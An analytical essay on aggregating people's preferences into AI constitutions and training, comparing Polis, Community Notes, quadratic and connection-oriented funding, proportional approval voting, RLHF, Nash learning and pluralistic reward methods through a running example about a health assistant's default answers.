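In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) try to automate the work that Huang and colleagues did by hand. They start with people's written statements about how AI should behave and annotators' reasons for preferring one answer to another. A language model rewrites these as candidate principles. Software then groups candidates with similar meanings, and the language model summarises the five closest to the centre of each group. In a survey, people preferred the resulting constitution to one from an earlier method that had to infer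 annotators' reasons. The choice of constitution made little difference to the trained models' benchmark scores.

Bell and colleagues' method groups statements by content, whereas Polis groups people by how they vote. Their method favours the general principles closest to the centre of all the statements, a measure they call a soft proxy for consensus. But a principle can be central because many similar people wrote something like it. Nobody votes on anyone else's principles, so the method can't show whether people who disagree about other things would accept them.

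### Community Notes

The best-known rule of this kind decides which corrections appear under posts on X, the social network that was formerly Twitter. Users write notes and rate how helpful other people's notes are. Community Notes doesn't divide users into groups. It estimates a position for each user and each note from the pattern of ratings, and predicts a rating roughly like this:

rating = overall average + user's generosity + note's helpfulness + (user's position × note's position)

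The last term accounts for users who like a note because it matches their views. X shows a note if its helpfulness is high enough after this adjustment.

In a simplified example, two camps sit at positions +1 and −1. If 90% of one camp and 30% of the other like a note, its helpfulness (including the overall average) is 60%, and its slant raises approval by 30 points in the first camp and lowers it by 30 in the second. A note that 70% of each camp likes scores 70% and has no slant. The note with broader support across the camps therefore wins here too, whatever their sizes.

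Averaging the camps' support penalizes disagreement between them less than multiplying it does. A note liked by everyone in one camp and 45% of the other would average 72.5% and beat the note liked by 70% of each, but under Polis's formula it would lose by 0.45 to 0.49. If one camp rejects a note completely, its average can still be 50%, while its product is zero. X can set its threshold high enough to exclude such notes, but a few dissenters would still lower the score less than they would under multiplication.

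### Paying for support from unlike people

Crowdfunding has produced the most detailed real-world record of a rule that rewards support from unlike groups. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, began using quadratic funding in 2018. Sponsors provide a pool of money, usually $50,000 to $200,000 per round, and donations from the public determine how it is divided. If donors give a project c_1, c_2 and so on, the formula sets its total funding at

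F = (√c_1 + √c_2 + … + √c_n)²

Under quadratic funding, if twenty people give a project $1 each, the formula allots it 20² = $400, including a $380 subsidy. If one person gives $20, the formula allots only $20, so there is no subsidy. Gitcoin then scales the subsidies up or down to fit the pool of matching funds. Before scaling, the project with twenty donors gets the same $380 subsidy whether they are strangers or all belong to one club.

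The squares are there to solve a problem with ordinary donations. A selfish donor compares her gift with her own benefit and ignores what everyone else gains, so useful projects get too little. Under quadratic funding, an extra dollar from donor *i* raises the total by (√c_1 + … + √c_n)/√c_i dollars. She keeps giving until her own benefit from that increase is worth a dollar, at which point

u_i′(F) = √c_i / (√c_1 + … + √c_n)

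where u_i′(F) is her benefit from one more dollar of funding. The right-hand sides add up to 1 across all donors. The last dollar of funding is therefore worth exactly one dollar to the donors as a group, which is the efficient point to stop.

However, Miller and colleagues prove that the formula overfunds a project if donors give even partly for other people's sake. In their proof, the last dollar's benefits to donors add up to a dollar, but each donor's benefit includes her share in other people's benefits. Since that total counts some benefits more than once, the last dollar's real benefit is less than a dollar. When the pool is limited, the excess comes out of other projects' subsidies. In their example, one project benefits two people and another benefits a single person, who has many friends donating for her sake. As the number of friends grows, her project's share of the pool approaches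 100%. Dworkin complained about the same distortion in votes cast on behalf of others.

Their alternative, connection-oriented quadratic funding (CO-QF), rewards pairs of groups instead of pairs of people. If nobody belongs to more than one group, and s_g is the total that members of group *g* gave, the raw subsidy is

the sum of √(s_g × s_h) over all ordered pairs of different groups *g* and *h*

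If all twenty donors belong to one group, there are no pairs of groups, so they earn nothing. If ten belong to one group and ten to another, they earn √(10 × 10) twice, or $20. When people belong to several groups, CO-QF splits their gifts among them. When it pairs two groups, it leaves out anyone who belongs to both.

With separate groups, this is the same as quadratic funding with each group treated as one donor. To see how much the grouping matters, suppose each of the twenty donors gets a benefit worth 5 × ln(F + 1) dollars from a project with funding *F*, and cares about the others enough that every benefit counts twice. The best level of funding is $99, where 100/(F + 1) equals 1. With *k* equal groups, an extra dollar from any donor raises *F* by *k* dollars, so people stop giving when 10k/(F + 1) equals 1.

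| Number of equal groups | Raw subsidy if each donor gives $1 | Funding if donors choose what to give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $9 |
| 2 | $20 | $19 |
| 5 | $80 | $49 |
| 10 | $180 | $99 |
| 20, as in quadratic funding | $380 | $199 |

Quadratic funding gives the project twice as much as it should get, but CO-QF can err further by giving too little. Total benefit minus cost is $331 under quadratic funding, compared with $342 under CO-QF with five groups and $281 with two. Ten groups would be ideal here, but nobody could know that without knowing how much the donors care about each other.

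Miller and colleagues ran simulations with 25 donors in five groups of five. They varied how much people cared about all the others combined, from a tenth as much as they cared about themselves to twice as much. Throughout this range, CO-QF produced more welfare than quadratic funding or plain donations, even when people cared as much about outsiders as about members of their own group. The example of the twenty identical donors suggests that this won't hold in general. If they cared about the others only a tenth as much as about themselves, the project would get $109 under quadratic funding but less than $30 under CO-QF with five groups, while the best level would still be $99. The simulations also had one project and unlimited subsidies, whereas Gitcoin's projects compete for a fixed pool.

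### The record at Gitcoin

To use CO-QF, Gitcoin had to put its donors into groups. It looked for public records of events they had attended or organisations they had joined, but only about 20% of donors had any. It then tried grouping people who had donated to exactly the same set of projects, and dropped the idea because colluding donors could look different by giving small amounts to a few random projects. In the end, everyone who donated to a project became a member of that project's group, with more weight in the groups of projects they had given more to. (An earlier version of CO-QF had stronger mathematical guarantees, but it spread the money so evenly that people at Gitcoin worried about whether good projects were getting priority.)

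Gitcoin has hosted 38 funding rounds since it introduced CO-QF in late 2023, and they have distributed about $4.5 million to projects. The managers of 32 rounds chose CO-QF or a hybrid with quadratic funding, and those rounds gave out about $4 million. Miller and colleagues report an adoption rate of 89%, which matches the share of the money, while the share of rounds is 84%. Most managers preferred the new method when they had a choice, but their choice doesn't show whether the projects it funded were better.

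Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds. Six said that quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects, and several called it a "popularity contest". All eight thought CO-QF distributed money better, and five said it gave a clearer picture of what would benefit the community. Four worried that CO-QF gave people less reason to take part, since a donation no longer guaranteed a subsidy and advertising was less effective.

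One manager complained that CO-QF penalised people who had independently reached the same conclusion. Donors who had each seen the same few projects repeatedly deliver good work would all support those projects, and the formula would treat them as connected. This is a serious flaw if donations are supposed to show which projects are good. As with the accurate judges who agree because they are right, we can't tell from a record of agreement whether people copied each other. Gitcoin's method has only that record to use, because it creates the groups from the donations themselves.

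CO-QF's designers also carried out this assessment, and one of them worked part-time at Gitcoin while designing the current version. They disclose this, and they took some care over the interviews by asking open questions and choosing managers who weren't Gitcoin employees and whom they hadn't spoken to before. But eight volunteers who already ran rounds on the platform are a small and friendly sample, and an independent team might have tried harder to find out whether donors and unsuccessful projects thought the results were fair.

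*A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) proposes using the same approach for decisions about AI alignment. Taking the square root of the funding CO-QF would award turns it into a voting rule. If groups don't overlap, each group's votes then count as the square root of their number. Suppose the nine organisations each cast one vote between refusal and cautions, with P, Q and R as the groups. Refusal gets √6 = 2.45 and narrowly beats cautions, which gets √2 + 1 = 2.41. So for separate groups, the voting version of CO-QF is equivalent to giving clusters square-root weights.

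### Why should unlikeness matter?

*Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) argues that "good" natural coordination and "bad" planned coordination are mathematically the same. It concludes that a funding formula should give more to projects with diverse supporters, and suggests that social networks could likewise consider who a post is popular with. The paper is right that the formula can't distinguish a group of friends from a group of fake donors, but unlike fake donors, each friend has a claim to be counted.

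If ballots are evidence, giving extra weight to agreement between unlike groups makes sense only when the groups get their information from different places, but Polis groups people by how they vote. Two groups that disagree about free speech may both have read the same mistaken article about overdoses, and a false statement based on it could get a very high score. Conversely, two groups of doctors might vote alike on everything even though they learned what they know from separate patients.

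If ballots are claims, it is harder to see why an extra supporter from a dissimilar group should count for more. If an algorithm put twenty patients who need the same feature into one group, CO-QF would give them no subsidy, even if each had given only for their own sake and there was no double counting to correct.

A better reason to reward broad support is that everyone has to live with the result. A constitution applies to people who would never have chosen it, and they have less reason to resent principles that most people like them accept. Huang and colleagues make a similar point when they cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues for seeking principles that people widely regard as fair rather than trying to find the true moral theory. This reason doesn't depend on anyone's ballot being worth less, but it does require that the groups can all accept some principles and that the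 developer can do without the ones they reject.

### Small groups and vetoes

The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that one small group united against a statement can prevent it from scoring highly, even if everyone else supports it. It presents this as protection against the tyranny of the majority, and sometimes it is, such as when a religious minority blocks a principle that would allow a model to mock its faith. But a small group that despised that minority could also block a principle requiring the model to treat all religions with respect.

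The score also doesn't measure how much a group would lose. It resembles maximin in that one unhappy group can defeat an option, but maximin compares how badly off people would be. In Polis, a participant who passes because she isn't sure lowers the score as much as someone who fears for her safety. As with hostile votes, guaranteed protections would guard better against serious harm.

Even if a principle is blocked, the model will still do something when the subject comes up. If P vetoes full answers, Q vetoes refusal, and the P bodies also reject cautions to improve their position, no option passes. The developer then either sets the default itself or leaves it to whatever the model learned elsewhere in training, so the vetoes take the decision away from the people consulted.

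The number of groups can matter as much as their opinions. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups. Suppose Polis split the 900 people from the earlier example into four groups, each with the same level of support for each statement as the 900 had together. Avoiding politics would now score 0.9⁴ × 0.3 = 0.20 and citing sources would score 0.7⁵ = 0.17, so the order would reverse without anyone changing a vote. Each extra group multiplies the majority's opinion into the score again, which restores some of the advantage the formula took from the majority. Extra groups also make any fixed threshold harder to reach. Support of 85% in every group gives a score of 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five.

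### Agreement on very little

Rules that favor common ground tend to select statements that are hard to disagree with. Almost everyone can agree that "The AI should be respectful," including people who would argue about whether a particular joke was respectful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and many of the disputes that led people to ask for public input are about such conflicts.

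Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, makes the more basic argument that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" because it collects votes on isolated statements and treats patterns in the votes as public agreement. She describes a Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis after one trial. Its leader couldn't see any connection between the statements the software had identified as consensus, and thought real consensus required people to talk to each other. Connor expects the problem to get worse if language models write the statements, as in an experiment where Polis's developers had Claude draft comments likely to win broad agreement. A model can presumably make a statement more acceptable by making it vaguer.

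The Dutch association is one case, and Connor says she found no other public criticism like its leader's. Common ground can also be specific. In the Uber discussion in Taiwan, it included a requirement to carry liability insurance, which is quite specific. It probably helped that participants were discussing one industry with concrete problems. A constitution for a general-purpose model covers everything from homework to suicide, so its principles have to be broad, and people can more easily agree on the words without agreeing on much else.

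A developer could record disagreement instead of dropping whatever divides people. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision has a main version and one or more minority versions with equal standing, along with a note of who supports each and why. To qualify, a disagreement has to survive informed discussion, concern values rather than facts, and belong to a constituency rather than scattered individuals. They compare the minority versions to dissenting opinions in court, which later judges sometimes adopt. They also point out that the record will show whether the same constituency is always in the minority, which a constitution containing only the winning text would hide.

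The health assistant might answer with cautions under the main version and refuse under a minority version from the P bodies. A clinic that treats people recovering from addiction could choose refusal for its patients, one of the uses Beltoft and colleagues suggest for minority versions. The P bodies' similarity would help them here, because a view needs a constituency to be recorded. But most users would get the main version, so the groups would still have to decide which version that is.

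## Can each group get its share without discounting anyone?

When the nine organisations choose a single default for the health assistant, only one option can win, so a fifth P ballot can change the whole result. A developer could instead count every ballot in full and divide the outcome in proportion to the votes. The P bodies would keep all six votes and get two thirds of the outcome, and the other three would get the remaining third. This works only if the outcome can be divided, as with a list of principles or answers that vary from one conversation to the next.

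### Places on a list

Suppose the developer wants a constitution of three principles for the health assistant, and each organisation approves as many candidate principles as it likes. The six P bodies all approve the same three principles on preventing overdoses. The Q and R bodies disagree about full answers, but they all approve the principle that the assistant should explain risks instead of withholding information. If the developer adopts the three principles with the most approvals, P's three win with six approvals each, and Q and R get none of theirs.

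*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed a minimum standard, called justified representation, that this result fails. If *n* voters are filling *k* places and at least n/k of them approve the same candidate, then at least one member of that group must approve at least one winner. The quota in the example is 9/3 = 3 ballots, so the two Q bodies and the R body have just enough to claim a place.

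There are enough P bodies to meet the quota twice, but justified representation guarantees them only one place. Extended justified representation is a stronger standard. If a group of at least ℓ × n/k voters approves ℓ candidates in common, at least one member must approve ℓ of the winners. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) also describes an intermediate version, in which the group's members must together approve ℓ of the winners. Because the P bodies cast identical ballots, the two versions are equivalent for them, and both guarantee P two places.

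The weaker standard allows something close to a correlation discount. One rule that satisfies it picks the candidate with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approved that candidate, and repeats. Aziz and colleagues give an example with 100 voters and three places. Ninety-eight people approve *a* and *b*, one approves *c*, and one approves *d*. The rule gives one place to *a* or *b* and the other two to *c* and *d*, so 98 like-minded people get no more than one person does. Extended justified representation rules this out because 98 is more than twice the quota of 33.3.

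Proportional Approval Voting, which dates from the 19th century, satisfies both standards. Each voter adds 1 to a list's score for the first candidate on it that she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The list with the highest total wins.

| Constitution | From P | From Q and R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three P principles | 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Two P principles and the one about explaining risks | 6 × (1 + 1/2) = 9 | 3 | 12 |

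To prove that it satisfies justified representation, suppose a group of n/k voters all approve the same candidate but none of the winners. Adding that candidate would raise the score by at least n/k. Removing any one winner would lower the score by 1/*j* for each voter who approves that winner, where *j* is the number of winners that voter approves. Added up over all *k* winners, these falls come to 1 for each voter who approves any winner and 0 for each voter in the group. The total is therefore at most n − n/k, so the smallest of the *k* falls must be less than n/k. Replacing that winner with the group's candidate would raise the score, so the list can't have been the best one.

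Copies still matter under this rule. If a seventh P body joins, the quota rises to 10/3, and the three Q and R ballots no longer guarantee a place. Under Proportional Approval Voting, those ballots still win a place when there are seven or eight P bodies. The two constitutions tie when there are nine, and the Q and R ballots lose the place when there are ten.

The rule can also penalise a small group for agreeing with everyone else. Suppose all nine bodies approve a principle about honesty, P approves two others, and Q and R approve the one about explaining risks. The best constitution now contains honesty and both of P's other principles, by 14 to 13.5, because honesty already counts as a win for Q and R. If Q and R pretended to oppose honesty, their principle about explaining risks would get in. A developer should be suspicious if a small group rejects something it would normally support.

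### A share of the answers

A developer can give each group a share of a single question by letting the model's answers vary. In the simplest scheme, the assistant picks a ballot at random for each conversation and follows that ballot's first choice. With *n* P bodies, it refuses with probability *n*/(*n* + 3).

| P bodies | Refusals under a proportional lottery | Refusals if the highest sum of utilities wins |
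|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 6 | 67% | 100% |
| 7 | 70% | 100% |
| 12 | 80% | 100% |

No single P body has much effect under the lottery. The seventh adds about three percentage points, whereas the fifth decides the whole outcome when utilities are added up. But an association that splits into six still raises its share from 25% to 67%, and fake ballots would raise a group's share in the same way. Proportionality limits the gain from extra ballots but doesn't remove it, so the developer still needs to verify identities and weight organisations by membership.

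Another weakness of the lottery is that it ignores second choices. With six P bodies, the assistant refuses 67% of the time, answers fully 22% of the time and answers with cautions only 11% of the time, although nobody dislikes that last option much. The expected total utility is 56.7, compared with 60 for always answering with cautions and 65 for always refusing. The Q bodies average 3.7 under the lottery, better than the 1 they get from refusal but much worse than the 7 they get from cautions.

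### Why standard training gives the majority everything

Training on people's comparisons doesn't normally produce anything like this lottery. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two answers, one preferred by very slightly more than half the annotators. If training maximises reward with no penalty for drifting from the original model, RLHF makes the model always give the majority's answer. If a few annotators switched, the model would always give the other one.

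Nash learning from human feedback was designed for the different problem of cyclic majorities, where most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of rewards can represent those preferences. Nash learning replaces rewards with a game between two models, in which each model's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to its opponent's. The goal is a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time. If some answer wins a majority against every other answer (a Condorcet winner), the model always gives that one. With six P bodies, the assistant always refuses, as it does under RLHF.

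The model does mix its answers when there is a cycle, but not according to the groups' sizes. Suppose 40% of people rank the options A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The Nash solution gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, so the 35% group gets its first choice less often than the 25% group.

Nash learning is easier to defend as a way to protect total welfare. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe results on distortion, which is the highest average reward any policy could achieve divided by the average reward the chosen policy achieves, in the worst case consistent with the data. When annotators' choices are highly sensitive to differences in reward, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice that of Nash learning, and no method limited to one anonymous comparison per annotator can do substantially better than Nash learning. That is a good reason to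 use Nash learning if the developer wants the highest total welfare and knows little about how strong people's preferences are, but it doesn't help a group of 49% that wants its share.

### Estimating shares from comparisons

To run a proportional lottery, a developer has to know what fraction of people rank each option first, and pairwise comparisons don't reveal this. Suppose half of a population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But B is the favourite of half the people in the second population and of nobody in the first.

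Comparisons do give an upper limit, as Kim and colleagues point out. Everyone who ranks an option first also prefers it to each rival, so its share of first choices can't exceed its worst result in any pairwise contest:

u_i = the smallest share of people who prefer option *i* to some other option

Their method gives each option a probability proportional to this limit, π_i = u_i / (u_1 + u_2 + …). Here is the calculation for the nine organisations:

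| Option | Worst pairwise result | Probability | True share of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuse | 6/9 | 55% | 67% |
| B: answer with cautions | 3/9 | 27% | 11% |
| C: answer fully | 2/9 | 18% | 22% |

Cautions gets more than its share because the comparisons are consistent with three bodies ranking it first. In this case, that helps the compromise option. Refusal gets 20% with one P body, 55% with six and 71% with twelve, so copying has a similar effect to the one it has in the exact lottery.

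Kim and colleagues show that the method satisfies two new conditions. The first, population-proportional alignment, requires each option's probability to be at least a positive fraction α of its share of first choices. In the example α is 0.82, because refusal and full answers each get a probability equal to 0.82 of their share. α can be lower. When every comparison among three options splits evenly, the method gives each option a third, so a group with half the people gets only two thirds of its share. With *M* options, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/*M* of its share.

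The second condition, population-bounded manipulability, limits how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by lying about its preferences. A group with a share *w* of the population can raise that probability to at most (1 + w)/2. The six P bodies could raise refusal from 55% to 60% by claiming to prefer full answers to cautions, but full answers would then become so common that the P bodies would be worse off overall. The condition covers only false ballots from a fixed set of voters, so it doesn't limit what the P bodies gain by adding voters, which raises *w*.

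Proportional alignment conflicts with Condorcet consistency, which requires the model always to choose a Condorcet winner when there is one. If an option beats every rival by 51 to 49, Condorcet consistency gives it every answer, while proportional alignment reserves some answers for the 49. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a position between the two by multiplying each u_i by e^(β·u_i) before calculating the probabilities. When β is 0, the probabilities don't change. When β is 5, the assistant refuses 88% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as β grows.

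One test of the new method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash learning each chose a film that people preferred to a random one about 78% of the time, but some films that people ranked first had no chance of being chosen. With β at 0, the new method chose a film that people preferred to a random one only 60% of the time, but every film got at least 49% of its proportional share. People who like popular films therefore do noticeably worse so that everyone else can get a share.

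The evidence from language models is weaker. In a test with simulated evaluators and questions about favourite colours, a small model trained with β at 0 gave the worst-served colour only 9% of its share, though a standard method gave it essentially nothing. In a second test, GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences for different levels of expertise and styles of writing. The worst-served group's figure rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for style but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for expertise. Kim and colleagues call these results initial evidence and say measuring proportionality in language models is still an open problem.

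### Several statements

The methods above work with a fixed set of options, but a language model can also write new ones. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses one to turn people's free-text opinions into a short list of statements that represents them proportionally. The method matches each of n participants to one of k statements, with about n/k participants per statement. The paper's standard, balanced justified representation, is met unless some group of n/k participants would all rate one other statement above a given level and all rate their assigned statements below it.

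The procedure builds the list one statement at a time. It finds the statement and group of n/k people for which the least satisfied person in the group is as satisfied as possible. It adds that statement, sets the group aside, and repeats the search among the rest. If the nine organisations choose three statements from the three defaults, three of the P bodies get refusal, and then the other three get it too. Among the remaining Q, Q and R, the lowest rating is 1 for refusal, 7 for cautions and 4 for full answers, so they get cautions. P's extra members give it two of the three places on the list, both filled by the same statement.

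The guarantee assumes that a model can predict how people would rate unseen statements and can write the best statement for a group. Fish and colleagues tested the first assumption with 100 US residents' views on abortion. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 87% of the time. It was worse at deciding which people belonged together, so they formed the groups in a separate clustering step and had the model write a statement for each.

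They then produced five statements, showed them to a new sample of 100 people, and matched each person to one. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented, which is impressive for a divisive subject. Fish and colleagues matched each person to one complete viewpoint because they expected that spreading representation across several statements would produce vague, inoffensive lists. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), extends the approach to statements with different costs and a total budget, and proves a weaker guarantee that allows for errors in the model's answers.

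The list gives a developer a good description of what people think, but a model can't follow it as an instruction because its statements represent opposite views on abortion. Someone still has to decide whether the model should present all five, pick one, or avoid taking sides.

### Several reward functions

Another approach is to train on several reward functions instead of one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each function a weight and requires the weights to match how annotators split between answers. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, functions with about 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. For the health assistant, three functions with weights of 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9 would match the nine ballots exactly.

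The number of functions doesn't have to grow with the number of people. If we draw *k* annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error on any comparison is p(1 − p)/k, where *p* is the share of people who prefer the first answer. This error is at most 1/(4k). So for a population of any size, some set of 25 functions has an average squared error of at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

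The method doesn't require data on who made each comparison or which group they belong to, but without that information, a perfectly calibrated set of functions may represent nobody. In the earlier example where every comparison splits evenly, a population whose members rank the options either A, B, C or C, B, A could end up with functions that rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. The developer would then be training a model for people who rank B first, although nobody in the population does.

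Halpern and colleagues built sets of eight functions on four public datasets, three of which used human judgements. Two to four functions were enough to match the observed splits better than any single function that always takes one side. This is easy to do when people are divided, because two exactly opposed functions with equal weight are equivalent to a coin toss. A coin toss has a smaller average squared error than the best single function whenever the average majority is below 75%, and it was 63% in one dataset and 74% in another. The more useful findings are that error kept falling until there were about six functions, and that the functions ranked new answers differently from one another.

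They also show how to remove outliers, meaning functions that disagree with the population much more often than the best possible function does. This could exclude someone who wants the model to be abusive, but the test measures unpopularity, not harm. With the strictest cutoff they allow, Q's function would count as an outlier in the health-assistant example, because it disagrees with a randomly chosen organisation on 70% of comparisons, while P's disagrees on only 30%. A developer who wants every group to have a share should instead remove harmful functions for a stated reason.

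### Which decisions can a developer divide?

Once a developer has several reward functions, it can train a model on each. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users a range of answers, letting each user choose a model, or picking a model at random according to the reward functions' weights. Showing a range works well for advice or brainstorming, where people can compare suggestions. Random choice suits stories and images, since it is fine for two requests for a poem to produce different styles.

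User settings are better still where possible, because users' choices determine the shares. Adding a seventh P body then has no effect on how often the assistant refuses. But many people never change a setting, so the organisations will still fight over the default. Settings also don't protect people the user might harm.

A list of principles is easy to divide, but two thirds of the principles may not give groups two thirds of the influence. If one of P's principles requires the assistant to refuse risky questions and Q and R's principle requires it to explain the risks, the assistant's response depends on which principle takes priority. One group could therefore prevail in every important case even though each group has its share of the text.

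A prohibition is the clearest example of something a developer can't divide. If the assistant refuses a question two thirds of the time, someone who asks it five times has an 87% chance of getting an answer at least once. The P bodies would get their two-thirds share, but the rule would protect hardly anyone. The developer could instead make one draw per user and stick to it, but then some patients with the same illness and the same question would be treated differently only by chance.

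Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the ballots are evidence or claims. If they are evidence, a lottery makes little sense. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that refusing is safer. Always refusing is right with probability 0.7, while refusing 70% of the time is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the ballots are claims, a lottery is easier to defend. When two people need the same dose of a scarce drug, tossing a coin gives each an equal chance and treats neither as less important. A weighted lottery extends this to groups of different sizes.

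But unlike the scarce drug, a default for dosage questions often allows a compromise. Every organisation rates answering with cautions at 6 or higher, whereas under the proportional lottery eight of every nine conversations end in an answer that some organisation rates at 1. A lottery is easier to defend when no compromise exists and the claims on each side are about equally strong.

Randomising also gives a share to views that shouldn't have one. If 1% of ballots are cast for insulting a religious minority, a strictly proportional model would do so in 10,000 of every million relevant conversations. The developer would have to first decide which protections to guarantee, then hold the lottery only among answers that respect them. Halpern and colleagues don't recommend matching the population on highly contested topics, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

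A set of decisions may be divisible among groups even when no single decision is. The permanent minority of 40% loses all twenty questions to a bloc of 60% when each question is decided separately. If the developer instead chooses the twenty answers together, using the scoring from Proportional Approval Voting, the majority gets its way on twelve questions and the minority on eight, with every ballot at full weight. Each answer is then a fixed default, so nobody's treatment depends on a random draw.

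The developer would have to keep basic protections out of the bargain. It would also have to monitor who writes the questions, since adding ten trivial ones would give the minority four more wins without the majority giving up anything important. The questions also need to matter about equally. If P and Q both care far more about dosage than about anything else on the form, winning eight questions about tone and length won't compensate the group that loses on dosage.
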